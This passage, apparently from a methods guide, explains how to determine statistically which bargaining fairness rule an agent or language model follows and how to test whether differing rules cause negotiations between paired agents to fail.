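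Suppose an agent answers 70 three times and then 0, perhaps because it confused A with B. If the model allows only normal errors, the evidence favours Nash by 86 to 1. Under the fuller model, it favours KS by 4.3 to 1, which is much more sensible.

The model also has to allow for rounding. Of the 190 proposals in the Norwegian experiment, 184 were multiples of 100 kroner and the rest were multiples of 50, so Cappelen and colleagues restricted the choices in their model to multiples of 50. In the running example, someone who follows KS will probably say 70, and counting only exact answers of 69.2 would miss that person.

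Economists often use random-utility models instead, in which an agent makes a mistake more often when the resulting loss is small. An agent that tries to maximise the Nash product would choose 50 or 70 fairly often, because either lowers the product by only 6%. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) adds a "tremble" to such a model, a fixed chance of error that doesn't depend on the payoffs. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take a similar approach to language models, estimating preferences and errors together because a low contribution to a shared pot could reflect either selfishness or poor planning.

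### How many answers are enough

The designer can tell a follower of Nash from a follower of KS by averaging the agent's answers and checking whether the result is above or below 64.6, the midpoint between 60 and 69.2. The average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of 10/√n, so it falls on the wrong side of the midpoint 32% of the time with one answer, 4.9% with 13 and 1% with 26.

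Distinguishing two rules that are d points apart with a 5% error rate takes about (2 × 1.645 × σ / d)² answers, so doubling the separation cuts the number to a quarter. The game that separates Nash and KS by 16.7 points needs four answers, so it is better to choose games with large separations before collecting more data.

Thirteen answers are a minimum. If the equal split is also a candidate, a Nash follower's average can be too close to either 50 or 69.2, and the error rate rises to 8.4%. Halving and random answers are a bigger problem. At the rates used above, they lower a KS follower's expected average from 69.2 to 66.3, barely above the cut-off, so the designer should compare likelihoods instead of averages and collect more answers.

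### Repeated answers from one model

Asking a language model the same question 1,000 times doesn't provide 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about its rule. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that answers from fresh conversations may be independent samples of how one model responds to one prompt. But they are not like answers from 1,000 people, because the same trained network produced all of them. They also share a prompt, so any quirk in its wording affects every answer.

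Suppose a model's typical award varies across wordings of the running example with a standard deviation of 6 points, and its answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 8. Together these give the standard deviation of 10 used above. The table shows how often the model would land on the wrong side of 64.6.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Total answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
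| 1 | 1 | 1 | 32% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 13 | 10 | 130 | 0.5% |

If answers to the same wording have correlation ρ, n of them are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this standard formula to repeated judgements by a model. Here ρ is 0.36, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 2.8 independent ones. With perfect correlation, all the answers in a cluster count as one, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

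The designer should therefore vary the wording, the order of the parties, the cover story and the answer format. Changing the numbers is even better, because it also changes what the rules prescribe. Repeating some scenarios is still useful for measuring noise. For each of their games, Abels and colleagues gave each model 500 scenarios, 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once.

The number of wordings and repetitions to use depends on which causes more variation. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models generate uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality but 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. Repetition accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. Dividing points is a different task,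 so a designer would need a small pilot to find the equivalent figures.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends starting the analysis by deciding what the independent unit is. To find which rule one model follows across wordings, the designer can average its answers to each wording and treat those averages as the data. For claims about language models in general, the unit is the model, and the workflow advises against generalising from fewer than five. Even with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time, according to *GYROval* (2026).

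Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, makes answers more consistent without adding evidence. Buchanan and Foster show that a language model's sampling is mathematically a random-utility model, with temperature as the size of the random part. Suppose a model choosing between 60 and 70 picks 60 with 51% probability at a temperature of 1. At 0.01, it picks 60 about 98% of the time, although the underlying scores for the two numbers are still nearly equal. If the model's weights are public, the designer can read these scores and see how close the choice was.

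### Frequency against distance

Even with good data, which rule fits best can depend on the measure of fit. In the group where half the agents choose 50 and half choose 69.2, Nash matches no answers exactly, while each of the other two rules matches half of them. Nash has the lowest average squared distance, at 92 compared with 184 for each of the others. All three rules have the same average distance, 9.6 points.

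Navarro and Veszteg's free negotiations over 150 hens show the same problem with real bargainers. The table gives their results across all twelve games, leaving out their rule based on the ratio of outside options. They measured distance over both parties' shares, so a split that is ten hens off for each party counts as 14.1.

| Rule | Agreements matched exactly | Average distance, Paris | Average distance, Tokyo |
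|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 45.5% | 20.3 | 20.8 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Equal gains | 24.4% | 17.3 | 13.1 |
| KS | 12.7% | 19.0 | 15.7 |

Equal money is the most frequent agreement, but of these five rules it has the largest average distance from the observed splits in both cities. Deal-me-out has the smallest. KS matches fewer than half as many agreements as Nash, but its average distance is about the same.

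Much of equal money's poor average comes from game 8, where nobody agreed to it and its average distance was 77 in Paris and 84 in Tokyo. Without game 8, equal money's average falls to 15.7 in Paris and 15.2 in Tokyo, compared with 12.8 and 9.2 for deal-me-out. Deal-me-out still has the better average, but its lead shrinks by about half.

Frequency is the better measure if agents apply rules exactly, but it counts a near miss as a complete failure and so penalises rules that prescribe awkward numbers. Distance gives credit for near misses but also favours a rule that lies between two groups. The likelihood is a reasonable compromise because it gives credit for near misses, and its allowance for random answers limits the effect of any one distant answer. It can still favour a rule in the middle if the designer fits a single rule to a mixed group.

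A regression can also be misleading. When Navarro and Veszteg used all six of their rules together to explain the agreements, equal money, deal-me-out and KS contributed significantly, in that order. When they removed the other three rules, the order became deal-me-out, KS, equal money. KS helped explain the agreements in both regressions, even though hardly any pair chose its split in the games where it differed from every other rule. A weighted blend of several rules can fit a mixed population well even if nobody in it follows that blend.

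Because the choice of measure matters this much, the designer should make it before seeing the answers.

### Estimating the mix of rules in a group

If agents follow different rules, the designer can estimate the share of each rule instead of choosing a single winner. In the model that Cappelen and colleagues fitted to the investment experiment, each student's likelihood is

L = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + s₃L₃,

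where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of strict egalitarians, liberal egalitarians and libertarians in the group. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the probabilities that a student of each type would have made that student's offers. A computer finds the shares that make the whole set of offers most probable. It estimates the weight that people put on fairness at the same time.

Comparing the model's fit with and without a type shows whether that type is needed. Libertarians were the smallest group, but leaving them out made the observed offers about 500,000 times less probable, far more than the loss of one free parameter would explain.

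After estimating each type's share of the population, the designer can use the same likelihoods to calculate the probability that a particular agent belongs to each type. Suppose Nash and KS are equally common and an agent gives 13 independent answers with normal errors. If the answers average 62, the probability that the agent follows Nash is 96%. If they average 64, the probability is only 67%, and the designer should leave the agent unclassified. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) uses these probabilities to check the whole model. If the types are right, most of the probabilities should be close to 0 or 1, and the share of people assigned to each type should match the estimated share.

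Studies with only one choice per person can still estimate the share of people who follow each rule by comparing groups. Preuss and colleagues did this with MBA students who divided money between two workers. They counted students as egalitarians if they split the money equally even when one worker had performed better, and as libertarians if they left all the money with the winner of a coin toss. To estimate the share of meritocrats, they took the share of students who favoured the winner when performance decided and subtracted the share who did so when luck decided. Different students made the two choices, so this method doesn't show which students are meritocrats, and it works only if the groups are alike.

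Preuss and colleagues also classified each student from repeated choices. This put 28.7% of students in the meritocrat group and 15.3% in the libertarian group, compared with 22.6% and 23.2% from first choices alone. The two sets of estimates don't differ significantly overall, but the libertarian share differs by about eight points, so small differences between groups shouldn't be given much weight.

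### Agents that mix rules, switch or follow none on the list

In the running example, an agent that always compromises between the equal split and KS would give A 59.6 points, so it looks like it follows Nash. We can distinguish the two rules by using a game with different numbers. In the earlier game where a point is worth $3 to A and $1 to B, the same compromise gives A 37.9 points, while Nash gives A 60.

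Another agent might follow the equal split in half of its conversations and KS in the other half. Its answers would also average 59.6, but if its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, its answers would have one of 13.9. Repeating one wording many times would show this extra spread. If the agent instead switches because the wording changes, it will answer each wording consistently. An accurate verdict would give the probability that such an agent follows each rule.

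An agent that switches between splits from game to game may still be following a single rule, such as deal-me-out. It is more troubling if the agent picks whichever rule benefits it most in each game. Cappelen and colleagues calculated that students who did this could justify taking 59.3% on average when the three ideals conflicted, compared with 50% when they agreed. The students took 73% and 71%, respectively. This difference isn't statistically significant, so most of them probably weren't switching in this way, though some may have been.

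The hardest agents to classify follow a rule that isn't on the list. Suppose an agent's 13 answers average 90. With normal errors only, a comparison between Nash and KS would assign the agent to KS with near certainty, although its average is 21 points from the KS split. The probabilities compare only the listed rules, so the designer also has to check whether the best one fits. With 13 independent answers, the average should rarely be more than about six points from the rule's split. If it is farther away, a better verdict is that the agent follows none of the listed rules.

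A pattern in the leftover answers can then reveal a missing rule. Judged by their repeated choices, 49.4% of the MBA students fit none of the three standard types. Preuss and colleagues found that about two fifths of this group were weak meritocrats, who rewarded luck but less than performance. The other three fifths had no dominant pattern, so labeling them as one type would add nothing.

### Testing the verdict on games held back

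A flexible enough rule can explain almost any answer after the fact. Suppose an agent awards A 69.2 points in the running example. KS explains this, but so does a weighted version of Nash that gives A 61.5% of the surplus because A has more "bargaining power". Navarro and Veszteg warn that such weights have little value unless they carry over to other situations. If the designer removes B's cap, KS prescribes 60/40, while the weighted rule still gives A 69.2. The agent's answer to this second game can distinguish the two explanations, as long as the designer didn't use it to set the weight.

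The designer should therefore fit the rules on some games and test them on others. Holding back some answers to the same prompts is a much weaker test, because a model that gives the same answer each time will pass regardless of which rule it follows. The test games should also be ones where the leading rules predict different splits.

Abels and colleagues tested the preferences of three open-weight models in this way, using three games about shared resources and public goods. Preferences estimated in one game helped predict the models' choices in the others, but estimates from fifteen simpler choice tests, many of them standard in economics, did not consistently help. A rule inferred from direct questions about fair splits may likewise fail to predict a negotiation, so at least one of the held-back games should resemble the situation the designer cares about.

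Noise limits how accurate a prediction can be. If answers scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points, even the correct rule will miss by 8 points on average, and a rule that is 9.2 points off will miss by about 11. The designer should also compare the rule with two simple predictions, that the agent always halves the points and that it always gives A the same share as before. If the rule doesn't beat both on the held-back games, the designer has no good reason to say that the agent follows it.

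## Pairing agents that follow different rules

A designer can test whether a difference in rules affects how often negotiations fail by pairing agents in known combinations, keeping the game the same and counting the failures. Knowing each agent's rule isn't enough, because agents may reach a deal despite having different ideas of a fair split, or fail to even when they share one.

The designer should first find out which rule each agent follows when it has nothing at stake, for example by having it judge as a spectator. If one agent consistently chooses the proportional split and another the equal split, the running example allows four pairings, since each agent can also play against a copy of itself.

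| A's rule | B's rule | A demands | B demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Proportional | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Equal split | Equal split | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Proportional | Equal split | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Equal split | Proportional | 50 | 20 | 70 |

When a proportional A meets an equal-split B, their demands exceed the pie by 30 points. When the same two agents swap roles, they leave 30 points unclaimed. In general, if A's rule gives A p points and B's rule gives A q points, B demands 100 − q and the demands exceed the pie by p − q. The demands therefore exceed the pie only when each rule gives the agent following it more than the other rule would.

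Assigning the roles at random and pooling all the mixed pairs would dilute the effect, because the demands conflict in only half of those pairs. The size of the conflict also depends on how far apart the two rules' splits are. If A follows KS and B follows Nash, the demands exceed the pie by only 9.2 points.

The designer should run the same pairings on a symmetric game, where the parties are identical and every rule gives 50/50, so a failure can't come from a difference in rules. Suppose the proportional A and equal-split B fail to agree in 40% of negotiations in the original game and 15% in the symmetric game, while same-rule pairs fail in 10% of negotiations in both. The difference in rules then accounts for (40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 percentage points of the mixed pair's failure rate. With 100 independent negotiations for each pairing in each game, the standard error of this estimate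 is about seven points.

The parties also need several rounds to negotiate. If each makes a single demand and the game ends, demands totaling 130 are certain to fail, so the result can be calculated without running the experiment.

### When incompatible demands still lead to a deal

Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, worked out when a disagreement about fairness makes a deal impossible. In their example, a person who receives a share x of the pie and considers s fair has utility

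x − β(x − s)²,

where β is the weight on fairness and no deal has a utility of zero. The smallest share this person will accept is

(1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)) / (2β).

Estimates of β from two earlier experiments were 6.0 and 7.7. With a β of 8, an equal-split B in the running example would accept as few as 30.5 points. If we extend the model by giving A's outside option a utility of 0.2, a proportional A would accept as few as 58.2. Together they need only 88.7 of the 100 points, so they can agree even though their demands add up to 130. If both put the same weight on fairness, they can no longer agree once β reaches about 18.

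Birkeland and Tungodden give an example of failed bargaining in which two executives divide a bonus. The first has produced four fifths of the output, but the second's product sells at a higher price and accounts for three quarters of the revenue. If each prefers the measure that favours them, the first considers 80% of the bonus fair and the second 75%. With a β of 8, the first will accept no less than 54% and the second no less than 50%, so no division satisfies both. Birkeland and Tungodden prove that fair shares adding up to even slightly more than 100% can prevent a deal if both parties care enough about fairness. If the fair shares add up to exactly 100%, some acceptable deal always exists.

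They also report an experiment in which participants earned money by typing words at a high or low price, then took turns making offers while the total shrank by 4% each round. Bargaining lasted more than five rounds in 22 of 97 cases where the parties differed in output or price, and in 1 of 15 symmetric controls, where they didn't. This suggests that differences slow agreement, but there were few controls, and the experiment didn't pair people by the rules they held.

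Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, came closer to the pairing design. They asked 72 students in Bochum how two hypothetical people should divide what they had earned through talent, effort and luck. The students then earned money in similar ways and bargained over it in pairs. In 131 of 182 first offers, the student's stated ideal conflicted with the fairness rule that would pay them most. Of these offers, 18.3% followed the ideal and 51.1% followed the more profitable rule. Students who had contributed more than their partner were the most opportunistic, at 91.8%.

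If people do this in the running example, A will claim 80 and B will claim 50 whichever rule they chose as spectators. Pairs with the same stated rule would fail about as often as mixed pairs. The designer should therefore check that each agent's opening demand matches its rule before counting a pair as mixed. Ideally, the designer would also ask for the rule again after bargaining, because only 34 of the 72 students gave answers that fitted the same ideal before and after.

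### Learning agents trained apart

In AI research, this kind of test goes back to Stastny and colleagues. In their simplest game, described earlier, two players repeatedly choose between two outcomes and get nothing if their choices differ. The first outcome is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 2 to each. A player who wants to maximise the total would choose the first, while one who wants to help the worse-off player would choose the second.

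Stastny and colleagues compared agents trained together with agents trained separately and then paired. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error and couldn't send messages. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had learned the same rule, and much worse if they had learned different ones.

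Generous agents can also fail in the simple game. If the first player wants to help the worse-off player and the second wants to maximise the total, each chooses the outcome that is worse for itself, and both get nothing. This need not happen in a division game, because two modest demands can both be met.

Their more complex game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, is more like a division. Some agents maximised the total, while others also penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the roles one way round and 0.92 with them reversed, on a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result under one of the rules. These scores match the arithmetic of demands if the low one comes from the pairing in which each agent's rule favours that agent.

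Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept more than one rule. If such an agent sees its partner following another rule on its own list, it picks again from the list instead of punishing the partner. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no rule in common. In the coin game, making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

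But flexible agents are easy to exploit. The table shows what A and B get in the running example when each accepts either one rule or both.

| | B accepts only the equal split | B accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts only the proportional split | No deal: 20 / 0 | 80 / 20 |
| A accepts both rules | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 or 50 / 50 |

If B accepts only its own rule, A gains 30 points by being flexible. But if B is flexible, A does best by refusing everything except the proportional split. So each party wants the other to be flexible. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is general, because an agent that accepts other rules gives its partners a reason to insist on the rule they like best. A designer can test for this by telling B that A accepts both rules. If B chose 80/20 as a spectator but now insists on 50/50, B is taking advantage of A's flexibility.

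### Negotiations between language models

Researchers have since paired language models, which can explain their demands and respond to each other's arguments. None of the experiments below first determined which fairness rule each model followed, so they are better evidence of how often negotiations fail than of why they fail.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations and reached a deal in 98.9% of them, despite having different habits. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. An OpenAI seller's usual 60% and a Qwen buyer's usual 70% add up to 130% of the surplus, the same excess as in the running example. With the roles reversed, their usual shares add up to only 70%.

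These averages measure outcomes, not demands or views about fairness. Still, they suggest that a conflict between models may have more effect on which one concedes than on whether they agree. When leading models from different companies negotiated, swapping which company's model was the seller shifted the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

A high agreement rate can also hide bad deals. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest group never did. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) likewise found that language models accepted most offers. The designer should therefore also record how long each negotiation took, how far each party moved from its rule and whether anyone accepted less than its outside option.

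Failures are more common when the instructions make models aggressive. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B negotiate over road space, one representing autonomous vehicles and the other human drivers. They reached a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road, and any unclaimed space stayed unused. After five rounds without a deal, each side got space in proportion to its traffic. Each row of the table covers the 135 negotiations in which the models also received information about traffic and safety.

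| Instructed to be fair | Reached a deal |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 31.9% |
| Human drivers only | 54.8% |
| Autonomous vehicles only | 83.7% |
| Both sides | 99.3% |

When both sides were instructed to be fair, only 72.6% of negotiations met the researchers' standard for using enough of the road. Most of the others left too much space unclaimed, as happens when A proposes an equal split and B a proportional one. Birkeland and Tungodden didn't pursue the case where fair shares add up to less than the pie, because they thought it was rare among people. It may be more common among models instructed to be considerate.

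The experiment compares greed with a general wish to be fair, so it doesn't show what happens when two specific rules conflict. Its nearest equivalent to a symmetric control is the case where both sides were aggressive and had equal traffic. Dividing the road equally or by traffic then gives the same 50/50 split, so a dispute between those rules can't explain a failure to agree. Yet these pairs agreed in only one of 15 negotiations, compared with 42 of 120 when traffic was unequal.

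One comparison suggests that ideas of fairness can hinder agreement. When only the model representing human drivers had been told to be fair, removing the information about traffic and safety raised the agreement rate from 54.8% to 70.4%. With that information, the model argued that human drivers' reaction times vary and that they need wider safety margins. It could therefore justify asking for more space as fair.

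*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* paired different models as well as copies of the same one. Two agents drew on a shared stock of resources for their own projects, and each knew only its own projects at first. Each could send up to five messages before ordering, and both got nothing if the orders exceeded the stock. This happened in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds, and in 24.7% of rounds where the agents' goals conflicted most.

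In the rounds with the most conflict, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini together over-ordered 10.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Sonnet and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. If models from different companies had incompatible rules, the mixed pair should have failed more often than the identical pairs. But two models from different companies may well follow the same rule, and two copies of one model can both be greedy, so the designer should group agents by the rule they follow rather than by who made them.

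Most of the equal requests that gave poor joint results in this study were probably a shortcut, although equal requests look like its clearest evidence of a fairness rule. Agents made equal requests in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of these gave worse joint results than the agents could have achieved. When the researchers let two of the models see each other's projects from the start, equal requests with poor results fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. An agent committed to equality for its own sake would have had little reason to change.

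### Do stated reasons change what a model accepts?

A's demand for 80 points may fail because B rejects the proportional rule, or because A never mentioned it. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) had GPT-4 offer another agent a 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3 split of ten tokens, in a respectful or dismissive tone and with a clear or vague reason. Binkyte told the agents either that they were collaborating or that they were competing.

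When the agents were collaborating, the responder accepted most equal splits whatever the tone, but accepted 6:4 only if the offer was both respectful and well explained. It almost always rejected 7:3, even with a good explanation.

This result is partly due to the instructions. Binkyte told the responder to assess the tone and the explanation before deciding, and the responder sometimes rejected equal splits because the proposer was rude. Each of the 24 combinations also had only five runs. The results show that a model can use these features when someone points them out, but not how much they matter in an ordinary negotiation.

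In the running example, the designer can have A demand 80 points in three ways: without a reason, with a polite but empty reason, and by pointing out that A produced 80 of the points. Both parties should already know who produced what, so that the message adds an argument but no facts. If B accepts more often only when A mentions production, B is responding to the proportional rule. If the empty reason raises acceptance just as much, B is responding to politeness.

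### Other reasons for a failed deal

The four pairings and the symmetric game help separate conflict over fairness from other causes of failure. The table shows where each cause should make failures frequent.

| Cause | Proportional A, equal-split B | Equal-split A, proportional B | Same rule | Symmetric game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different fairness rules | Yes | No | No | No |
| Each party picks the rule that favours it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
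| Unequal numbers confuse the agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two agents misread each other | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed pairs only |
| Instructions make both agents greedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Opportunism and confusion produce the same pattern here. To tell them apart, the designer can show the total of the two demands after every round and have each agent calculate its payoff from every offer. Confused agents should then fail less often, while opportunistic agents should behave as before. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* ruled out poor calculation more directly, by using only problems that every model could solve alone with full information.

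A designer can easily mistake a misunderstanding for a conflict of principles. In the same study, giving one pair of models full information about each other's projects cut the share of rounds in which they misjudged each other from 37.5% to 1.0%. With or without that information, an agent agreed to a plan and then abandoned it in about 14% of rounds. In the running example, if A accepts 60/40 and then orders 80, the designer should count that as a broken agreement, separate from a refusal to agree.

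The opening offer can also determine the result, whatever rules the parties follow. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models could work out what the other side valued but often failed to use this knowledge, and that their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If B settles for 20 points when A opens by claiming 80, but gets 45 when B opens by claiming 50, who opens may matter more than either party's rule. Each pairing should therefore include some negotiations that A opens and some that B opens.

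Changes in demands over time provide another clue. A proportional A has a reason to keep asking for 80 points but no reason to raise its demand to 90 because B was rude. In a companion paper on the road experiment, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), a model raised its claim in response to a pushy or dismissive message in all 330 failed negotiations, but in only 2.7% of the 750 successful ones. The researchers note that this doesn't establish a cause, but it looks more like escalation than like two parties standing by fixed principles.

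Prompts can make agents stubborn. If the designer tells A to accept nothing below 80 and B to accept nothing below 50, the negotiation is certain to fail, and the failure reveals nothing about the models. A better design varies the strength of the instruction, from "you consider this split fair" to "refuse any other split". If negotiations fail only with the strongest wording, different views of fairness alone weren't enough to prevent a deal.

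Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that their software had recorded some agreements reached in free conversation as failures. After they corrected the records, one model's success rate was about 97%, and requiring offers in a fixed format raised it to 100%. With 30 negotiations per condition, a single missed agreement lowers the rate by more than three percentage points.

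If mixed pairs still fail more often after these checks, the designer can give both parties the same rule and leave everything else unchanged. For example, an earlier contract might state that the firms share hours in proportion to their repairs. If agreement recovers, the lack of a common rule was probably the cause. But any suggested number might help two parties settle, so another group should receive an arbitrary proposal, such as 63/37 from a random draw. If that group agrees as often as the group with the contract, the contract helped mainly by giving the parties a number to settle on.
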